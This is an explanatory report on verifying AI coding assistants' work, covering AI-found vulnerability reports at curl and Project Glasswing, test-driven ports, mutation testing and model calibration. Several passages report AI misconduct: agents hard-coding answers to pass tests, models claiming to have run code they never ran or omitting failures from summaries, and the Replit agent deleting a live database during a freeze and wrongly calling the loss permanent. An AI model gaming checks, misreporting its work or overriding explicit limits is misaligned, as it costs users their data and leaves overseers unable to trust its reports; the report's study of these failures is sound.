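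Repeating a request raises the chance of at least one hit. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has an 8% chance of a hit, 28 runs give a 90% chance of at least one; at 1%, it takes 230 runs. False positives also increase in proportion to the number of runs. By the ratios Heelan reports, the 28 runs would produce roughly eight false positives and the 230 runs more than a hundred. More runs make a hit more likely but don't make any single report more believable, which only checking it can do.

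### What newer models find

Models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities (bugs that weaken a program's security) since o3. The best scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

That is the equivalent of Heelan's 8 in 100, though the test was easier for some flaws and harder for others. It does not show what share of the reports were true, which Heelan also counted. Of the about 36 reports that o3 made on the shorter code, 22% were right. The nearest recent equivalent comes from the maintainers of curl, who in November 2026 judged all 45 vulnerability reports in a batch from Anthropic's scanning service. They found that 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The code,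 tools and instructions all differed from Heelan's, and nobody knows how many flaws in curl the scanner missed.

### False reports and real ones at the curl project

Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. A small group led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. For years the project paid a reward, called a bug bounty, to anyone who reported a real vulnerability.

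Chat assistants made it easy to write reports that looked genuine. Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes reports that contained made-up function names, and others that flagged code only because it used a common C function such as `strcpy`. The reports were long and elaborate, and a maintainer had to check every claim by hand before rejecting it. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. A few false reports arrived afterwards.

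By then AI tools were also finding real flaws in curl. In one week of December 2025 the project received six reports, of which two were plainly AI-written nonsense and one was real, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The following March, Stenberg ran an AI code analyser at its most thorough setting and got a list of almost 100 issues. He put its accuracy at 80% to 90% in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*. None was terrible, but the project was glad to fix several.

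In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, from autumn 2026, Stenberg reports that submissions describing invented vulnerabilities have practically vanished since the spring. The new difficulty is the number of reports that deserve an answer. Willison (2026) quotes a May post in which Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and wrote that he was working more than ever before.

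The share of findings that turn out to be vulnerabilities has hardly changed. The table adds figures from two more of Stenberg's weekly emails, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* and *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and from his *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), which describes a scan by a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

| Batch | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
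|---|---|---|
| All reports in one week, December 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| All reports in one week, April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| One week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The early false reports often had no basis, but most of the later rejected findings are real bugs that do not harm security, or behaviour that the project intends. The Mythos scan labelled all five of its findings "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but three were issues that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug, according to SecurityWeek.

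Some of the AI-assisted work on curl has been excellent. Engineers at the security company Aisle, using their own AI tools, found flaws that led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. They also wrote dozens of changes to the code themselves. In September an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time and supplied a packaged environment for reproducing it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

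Most of the useful reports came with a program that maintainers could run to check within minutes whether the fault existed. Without one, a made-up vulnerability leaves them searching the code for a fault that isn't there. Stenberg notes that writing such a program used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes a prompt or two. Aisle also had skilled people review the findings and work on fixes. It is hard to say how much each of these helped, because the models improved and the bounty ended at about the same time.

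A report with a working demonstration can still be wrong about whether something is a vulnerability, or even a bug. Anthropic's 45 reports to curl in November came with demonstrations, and often with suggested patches. The maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have replaced correct code with a version that had the flaw it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Part of the increase may be because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

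Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classified far too many things as vulnerabilities. A demonstration proves that a program misbehaves under some combination of settings, but the maintainers still had to judge whether any curl user would ever use that combination, which took several days. They had not yet dealt with eleven of the bugs when he wrote, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme.

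Since 26 October 2026, to handle the load, the project has also required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. The drawback is that attackers can read about these flaws before a release fixes them.

### Thousands of findings and a few hundred fixes

Other projects besides curl also lack enough people to check findings. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to find flaws in important software with its strongest models. The project scans open-source software and keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed the ledger in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were labeled "fixed", 4,866 more had gone to maintainers,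 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and 193 were still waiting.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication, but its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives more complete information for the same date.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
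|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The figure of 217 repairs is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, notes that Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, nearly three times as many. The other 412 are presumably among the 4,866 entries that the ledger still lists as reported, because those entries and the 217 add up to almost exactly the number of findings Anthropic says it has reported.

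VulnCheck bases its claim that fixes have stalled on the same label. Entries marked "fixed" rose by only 15 between September and November. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. The count was 97 in May, according to dashboard figures in a mailing-list post (Openwall, 2026).

Still, maintainers have patched only about 12% of what Anthropic has sent them. The other 88% are not necessarily false, since a maintainer may not have read the report yet, may agree with it but lack the time to act, or may consider the bug too minor to fix. The low fix rate shows that findings arrive faster than people can deal with them, but not how many are worth dealing with.

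Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were true positives, but VulnCheck doubts this because of the duplicates and withdrawals. They define true positives differently. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as true if the outside firm confirmed it as real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. VulnCheck also cites curl, which at that point had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg's later count shows that most of the rejected reports described real bugs. The true-positive rate for the curl batch is 91%, close to Anthropic's figure, if all real bugs count, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do.

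The 94.2% figure covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and they aren't a random sample because Anthropic puts critical and severe findings first. It excludes the 3,225 reports sent without an outside review, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives. Poireault describes all the entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, but they include these reports. The models also exaggerate how severe flaws are. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

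Both sides agree that people are the bottleneck. Anthropic writes that human review limits how fast it can report findings, and that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they haven't had the capacity to report. In the meantime, other people find the same bugs. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. In October, Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, which sends reports straight to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

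Maintainers may fix more of the findings they receive if each one is checked before it is reported. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, says it gives every finding a second check and a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are KIberblick's own, and it may have picked smaller or more responsive projects, so the comparison with Anthropic's 12% is only suggestive.

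Assistants can also propose patches, which need as much checking as the reports. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities. Both had a low rate of complete repairs, which close every known route to the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the root cause. The study deliberately used difficult flaws, so it provides little evidence of how well the models repair simple ones.

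### A port that tests could judge

Assistants do much better on hard problems when a program can check the answer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude agents supervised by one engineer translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used Claude Fable 5, which the company had not yet released.

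One person can't have read all 535,000 lines, which would take about six months of full-time work at 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for a careful reader. Instead, the main check on the translation was Bun's test suite. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes the port as mechanical and driven by the tests. Willison (2026) adds that Sumner did trial runs before the full translation and used adversarial review, in which some agents look for faults in the work of others.

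This method works unusually well for a port because the old program defines the right behavior for any input. Reviewers can identify a difference without first deciding whether it matters to users. There is no such reference for finding vulnerabilities, which is largely why 45 reports could keep curl's maintainers busy for days, while one person could supervise a port of 535,000 lines.

After the test suite, the Rust version was tested in ordinary use. By 19 July it was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on what Willison (2026) took to be millions of devices. He identified it from the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Everyone else could get it only as a canary release, an early version for people willing to try it. Willison repeats Sumner's comment, "Boring is good", which suggests that users had noticed no serious fault so far. But Sumner was judging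 his own port after a short time in use, and rare faults take longer to appear. A list of things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one would be better evidence than the tests or the lack of complaints.

Stenberg makes a related point about two attempts to rewrite curl in Rust. In one, AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. This doesn't surprise him, since curl has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and the agents could keep revising the code until the tests passed. But in those weeks the curl project merged more than 300 changes, about 200 of them bug fixes, and the rewrite includes none of them. Passing the tests shows only that the rewrite matched an earlier version of curl in the behavior the tests covered.

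### A procedure for hard problems

The order in which you do the work matters more than which assistant you choose. Suppose an online shop's queue for sending order confirmations loses about one job in a thousand, and two engineers have failed to find the cause.

An engineer should first write down what would count as solving the problem. For the lost jobs, a good criterion is that every job runs exactly once and the queue is no more than 5% slower than before. If the criterion were only "no more lost jobs", an assistant could meet it by processing one job at a time, which would be far too slow. The curl reports also went wrong at this stage, because the scanner's definition of a vulnerability differed from the maintainers'. Anyone looking for vulnerabilities in another project's code should first read its security policy and documentation.

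Before the assistant proposes anything, the engineer has to write a test, since she doesn't start with failing tests as in Valsorda's debugging report. Her script sends 3,000 jobs through the queue and counts how many come out. She runs it on the faulty code first to make sure it can fail. If the faulty code loses one job in a thousand, the chance that all 3,000 get through by luck is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

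A 3,000-job test that a useless fix has a 5% chance of passing is adequate for a single proposed fix, but too lenient for twenty. If all twenty are useless, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running 10,000 jobs instead reduces that chance to about one in a thousand. An engineer who plans to try more fixes therefore needs a stricter test.

The same is true of any imperfect check. If it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

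(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is again the share of all answers that are right. The table shows what this means at the two success rates Heelan measured.

| Wrong answers that the check lets through | 8% of answers right | 1% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% of accepted answers are wrong | 95% |
| 5% | 37% | 83% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

On a problem that the assistant rarely solves, a check that catches 95 of every 100 mistakes still passes mostly mistakes. (Test suites have gaps of their own, so these shares are rarely known exactly.)

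The engineer then starts twenty attempts, each in a new conversation with its own copy of the code. She keeps the test script where the agents can't edit it. Bi and colleagues' results on production faults suggest that a strong model often fails the same way each time, so it helps to vary the attempts by using a second model or supplying different logs. If thirty independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 10%, and it is time to gather new evidence.

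Suppose three attempts pass, but two are the same fix, so she has two different patches to read. One resends every lost job. The other closes a gap that let two workers each assume the other had taken a job. Both meet the definition of solved, but only the second removes the cause. Reading the two short patches takes her half an hour, whereas reading all twenty would have taken most of a day.

She sends the queue's maintainer one patch and the test that fails without it, with a short paragraph in her own words at the top. Stenberg asks for this kind of paragraph because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. For a project outside her company, she would also check the issue tracker and the latest version first, since someone may already have reported or fixed the fault.

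Solutions to some hard problems, such as how to divide a large system into services, can't be checked automatically. An engineer has to read each proposal herself, so it makes sense to ask the assistant for two or three, and no more than she has time to examine properly.

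## Checking fixes, tests and reports of finished work

Suppose a coding agent working on the online shop's discount bug writes, "I fixed the bug, added a test for it, and all 212 tests pass." Its claims about the code, the new test and its own actions each need a separate check, because any of them can be false while the others are true. The patch may break a feature that no test covers, the new test may pass whatever the code does, and the agent may never have run the 212 tests.

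### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked whether the people who maintain software projects would accept AI-written fixes that pass the projects' tests. It recruited two active maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

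The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, a figure METR adjusted for their inconsistency. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged (added to the main code), without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. Before this adjustment, they rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model, LeadDev reports.

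The allowance is rough. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers are as likely to refuse a good AI patch as a good human one. But neither problem is large enough to explain the whole gap.

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly because fewer of its patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reduced the quality problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. According to The Decoder, many refusals were for basic functional errors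 rather than style.

The agents in the study had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the remaining problems. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which may have made the review more lenient than a real project's. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 probably do better, though nobody seems to have repeated the review with them.

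An earlier, much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), did count missing tests. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. One was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

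METR's researchers, not the maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. The table lists the problems in each group.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
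| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Four passing patches are too few to estimate reliably how often such patches are good enough to accept. Even if half of them were, four in a row would be refused one time in sixteen. The projects also have stricter standards than most company code has to meet. Still, one of the four patches had a serious functional fault that the tests had missed.

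Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from an open-source change are often written for that particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, and found a wrongly rejected fix for one of 27 issues. On these tasks, a failing result was therefore a much more reliable sign of a patch's quality than a passing one.

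### Tests that pass whatever the code does

Many AI-written changes come without any new test. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined changes written by coding agents and merged into established GitHub projects in May and June 2026. For five of the agents, the share of changes that touched any test file ranged from 17.5% (Google's Jules) to 40.8% (OpenAI's Codex). Some changes, such as corrections to documentation, don't need a test.

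When an assistant does write a test, the test can look thorough and check nothing. In the shop example, customer A's 20% discount leaked to customer B, who should pay full price. An assistant might write this test for the repair:

```python
def test_discount_does_not_leak():
    a = Customer(overrides={"discount": 20})
    b = Customer(overrides={})
    settings_for(a)
    assert "discount" in settings_for(b)
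```

The test passes on the faulty code as well as the repaired code. It loads the two customers' settings in the order that triggers the bug, but its last line only checks that B's settings contain an entry called `discount`, which they do whether the value is 0 or 20. The last line should be `assert settings_for(b)["discount"] == 0`. A coverage tool would report 100% and miss the problem, because it only measures how much of the code the tests run, and this test runs every line of `settings_for`.

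The quickest way to expose such a test is to break the code on purpose. If the programmer removes the `.copy()` that fixed the bug and the test still passes, the test doesn't check the fix. Mutation testing automates this with a tool that makes many small faults in the code, called mutants, and runs the tests against each one. If no test fails, the mutant has survived, and the programmer has found something the tests don't check.

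The table shows whether three possible assertions pass or fail when a tool puts three faults into the repaired function. "Fails" is the good result, because it means the test detected the fault.

| Deliberate fault | B has a discount entry | B's discount is 0 | A's discount is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `.copy()` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Delete the line that applies a customer's own settings | Passes | Passes | Fails |
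| Return empty settings | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The assistant's assertion catches only the crudest fault. The corrected assertion catches the original bug but would miss a fix that wrongly removed everyone's discount. Checking both A and B catches all three faults.

Some mutants survive because they are harmless. Replacing `DEFAULTS.copy()` with `dict(DEFAULTS)` changes the text of the program but not what it does here, so no test should fail. Few projects have used mutation testing routinely, partly because people have to sort out these mutants by hand. Language models may reduce the work. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025) had models create 9,095 mutants of Meta's Android code, aimed at privacy faults, and then write tests to catch them. This produced 571 tests. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests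 they saw but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

Mutation testing doesn't show whether a test expects the right answer. Suppose an assistant runs the faulty shop code, sees that B gets 20% off, and writes a test that expects 20. That test would catch plenty of mutants of the faulty code, but it would also fail if someone fixed the bug. The expected value has to come from a source other than the code, such as the shop's pricing rules or, in Valsorda's case, published test vectors.

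An agent can also make tests pass by cheating, for instance with code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output. Anthropic measures this with coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when told not to, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the model's April 2026 system card (the document in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests). For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. Telling an agent not to cheat evidently isn't enough to prevent it, though cheating should be much rarer in ordinary work because most real bugs have an honest solution.

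### Reports of work that did not happen

An assistant generates its account of its work the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the account matches the commands that actually ran.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code anyway. When a user asked for a random prime number, the model gave a long number and described the Python program that had supposedly generated and tested it. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, and the model blamed a copying mistake instead of acknowledging that there had been no program. In another conversation, it said it had run the code on a MacBook Pro.

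Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several causes. One is that OpenAI's system removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how the model had reached an answer, that reasoning was no longer in its context, and a made-up program was a plausible reply. The researchers also found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did.

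That version of o3 is long out of date, and system cards from 2026 report lower rates on related tests. In one test, the user asks for something that requires a tool the model doesn't have, and an honest model has to say so. In another, Anthropic gives the model a prewritten coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as a feature that was never built. Anthropic then asks an open question about how the work went and counts the summaries that leave out the failures.

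| Test | Model | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request needs a missing tool | Best model before Mythos Preview | 38.2% |
| Request needs a missing tool | Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% |
| Summary of a session with hidden failures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Summary of a session with hidden failures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Summary of a session with hidden failures | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 4.6% |

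The figures for missing tools come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, as reported in hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic published the 3.7% in its card for Opus 4.8. The other two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The difference between 3.7% and 4.6% is too small to matter, but the fall from 65.2% is very large.

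A low score on the summary test doesn't mean a model's reports are safe to accept unchecked. In the test, the failures were already in the transcript and the model only had to mention them, but in real work it may not have run the command that would reveal the failure. Users of Claude Code have reported that Opus 4.8, the model with the lowest rate in the table, made up command output. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects several of these reports. In one, the agent had started several commands at once and some were cancelled. Such reports show that the fault exists, but not how common it is.

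*Mythos 5* had a similar problem at Anthropic. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the June card describes recurring failures in 886 real internal sessions, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and stating guesses as facts.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives the best estimate for ordinary work. It examined 8,600 real transcripts from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its authors' own company, using a language model to judge whether the agent had oversold its success, for example by declaring an incomplete task done or hiding a continuing error. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day would encounter one about every six working days. The figure leaves out milder exaggeration, and it is no guide to choosing a model, because each model worked on a different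 set of tasks.

Newer models have not improved in every respect. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often goes along with instructions to state something false. The best-documented fault of its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, is less serious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task, but it then typically lists what remains or offers to continue, so the programmer knows the work is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

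### The Replit database

A false report can also concern the state of a running system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts programs. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

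When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the feature according to which a rollback also reverses database changes, so the documentation could have shown that the agent was wrong.

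Programmers mostly worry that an agent will report success too early. Here the agent wrongly reported that the damage was permanent, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or not known the recovery options.

The agent also said that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This explanation is no more credible than its statement about the rollback, although news reports repeated it as a confession. Like o3's account of its Python program, it is a plausible story written after the event. The command log would show what the agent did, but not why.

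Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing anything. NDTV adds that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and pointed out that backups already allowed a one-click restore. Separating the databases is the most important change because it protects live data even when an agent ignores an instruction or misreports what it has done.

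### A checklist for accepting a fix

The steps below are in order, because a test that passes on the faulty code makes its later success meaningless.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the new test on the old code and see it fail | A test that checks nothing, or that tests for a different bug |
| 2. Run the same test on the new code and see it pass | A fix that doesn't work |
| 3. Read the whole change, including test and configuration files | A patched symptom, code written to satisfy the test, a weakened or deleted test, unrelated edits |
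| 4. Run the older tests, as they were before the change | Damage to other features |
| 5. Look directly at the logs, files or database | Commands that never ran, errors that the report left out, missing data |

In the shop example, the programmer copies the new test into a separate folder that holds the old code, where it should fail because that code gives B a 20% discount. She checks the exact error message, because a missing import or a misspelt name would also make the test fail, without showing that it detects the bug. If the assistant's original test passes, she corrects the assertion before continuing.

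She starts reviewing the change by reading the list of altered files. A one-line repair that touches nine files needs an explanation, and a new package needs the checks on names and versions described earlier. Then she checks whether the change removes the cause of the fault. An agent could pass the new test by setting B's discount to zero just before checkout, but that would leave the shared settings faulty and remove discounts from customers entitled to them.

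Projects often merge an agent's code without human review, or at least without a record of it. Of the 230 merged changes that Amplifying examined, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The developer who ran the agent may have read the code privately in some of those cases, but half of Codex's changes were merged within 11 minutes.

The older tests should come from the version before the change, because the agent may have edited them. Many projects have a server that runs all the tests whenever someone proposes a change, and its result doesn't depend on the agent's report. The programmer still needs to check that the change didn't alter the server's configuration or make it skip a test.

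The last step is to check records that the model didn't write. Coding agents usually log each command and its output separately from the model's summary, so any test run mentioned in the summary should appear in the log. But if an agent runs `pytest | tail -5` to show only the last five lines of a long test report, most shells by default report whether `tail` succeeded, not whether the tests did. A script that reads only that result will record a success even if tests failed, so the programmer should check how many tests ran, passed, failed and were skipped. If the agent changed data, she should query the database herself and compare the number of rows with the number in the last backup.

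## Deciding how far to trust an answer

A programmer who runs the whole checklist on a fix has good reason to accept it, but nobody can do that for every answer in a working day, so most answers get only a glance. To decide which ones need more, programmers have to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, how much they would learn from checking it, and how much harm a mistake would do. Neither the assistant's confidence nor the programmer's own impression is a good guide to how likely an answer is to be right.

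### Calibration in models and in people

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An inaccurate model can therefore be perfectly calibrated, for example if it is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 60% confidence is accurate but not well calibrated.

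A well-calibrated user relies on an assistant's answers about as much as their accuracy warrants. Overreliance means accepting them more often than that. A programmer who relies on them too little, rechecking every line of answers that are nearly always right, loses the time the assistant could have saved. The same person can make both mistakes, for example by accepting an answer about an obscure library without checking it and then rewriting a correct Python loop.

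Fluent wording encourages overreliance because readers are used to judging people by it. A colleague who doesn't know the answer will often hesitate or change the subject, but an assistant generates right and wrong answers in the same way, so its wrong answers can be just as fluent. A feature of an answer is evidence that the answer is right only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. If 98% of an assistant's right answers are fluent and 97% of its wrong ones are too, fluency is almost useless for telling them apart.

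### Whether a model's confidence matches its code

Researchers can get a confidence figure from the probabilities that a model computes for each token, or they can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tried both with three models of the time, including GPT-3.5. The models wrote short functions, completed single lines in real projects and repaired one-line bugs. The researchers then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error:

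ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of those right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 50% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0, or 0.15.

A model can score a perfect zero on this measure without being any use. If it is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer, there is no gap, but the figure doesn't help anyone choose between answers. So Spiess and colleagues also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They compared it with the score for always quoting the overall success rate r:

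skill = 1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r))

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than quoting the average. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

The models did badly by these measures. GPT-3.5's line completions passed their tests 33% of the time. Its ECE was 0.46 for average token probability and 0.42 for the confidence it stated when asked. Only 52% of completions with an average token probability above 90% passed. The best skill score for any unadjusted confidence measure was about 0.05, and many were far below zero.

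Token probabilities are a poor guide to whether code is correct because they measure how likely the text is. The models estimated that likelihood well, but a line made entirely of likely tokens can still do the wrong thing. A correct line can also have a low probability, because there are usually several ways to write it. About half of the GPT-3.5 completions that passed their tests differed from the line in the original project.

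Past results can correct a model's confidence. If answers with 90% confidence have been right 60% of the time, software can report 60% instead. A standard method for this cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but partly by giving every answer nearly the same figure, and the best skill score rose only to 0.15. The correction could need more than 64 answers with known results before it helped. It also didn't carry over between kinds of task. When Spiess and colleagues applied a correction learned from single lines to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

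All three models are long out of date. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same problem in two open models, though these aren't recent either. One of them, DeepSeek, had an average token confidence of 95.1% in programs that passed their tests and 94.3% in programs that failed. The gap was slightly larger for the least confident tenth of the tokens, at 64.2% and 60.7%. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that reading these numbers requires programmatic access to the model. Someone using a chat window usually can't see them and has to ask the model how confident it is.

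In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three much stronger models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks that typically need changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests. It made its estimate before the attempt, after reading the finished patch, or after following instructions to look for bugs in the patch.

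| Model | Patches that worked | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate in the table is far too high, partly because the tasks were hard. A reviewer that always answers "75%" would look well calibrated if three-quarters of patches worked, but looks very overconfident when only a quarter do. Difficulty doesn't explain why the estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. Given one patch that worked and one that didn't, a model that had read both gave the working patch the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

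Estimates made before the attempt did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how it looks and away from how hard the task is. Doubts that arose partway through an attempt were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% between the first and third quarters of its attempts, and fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded.

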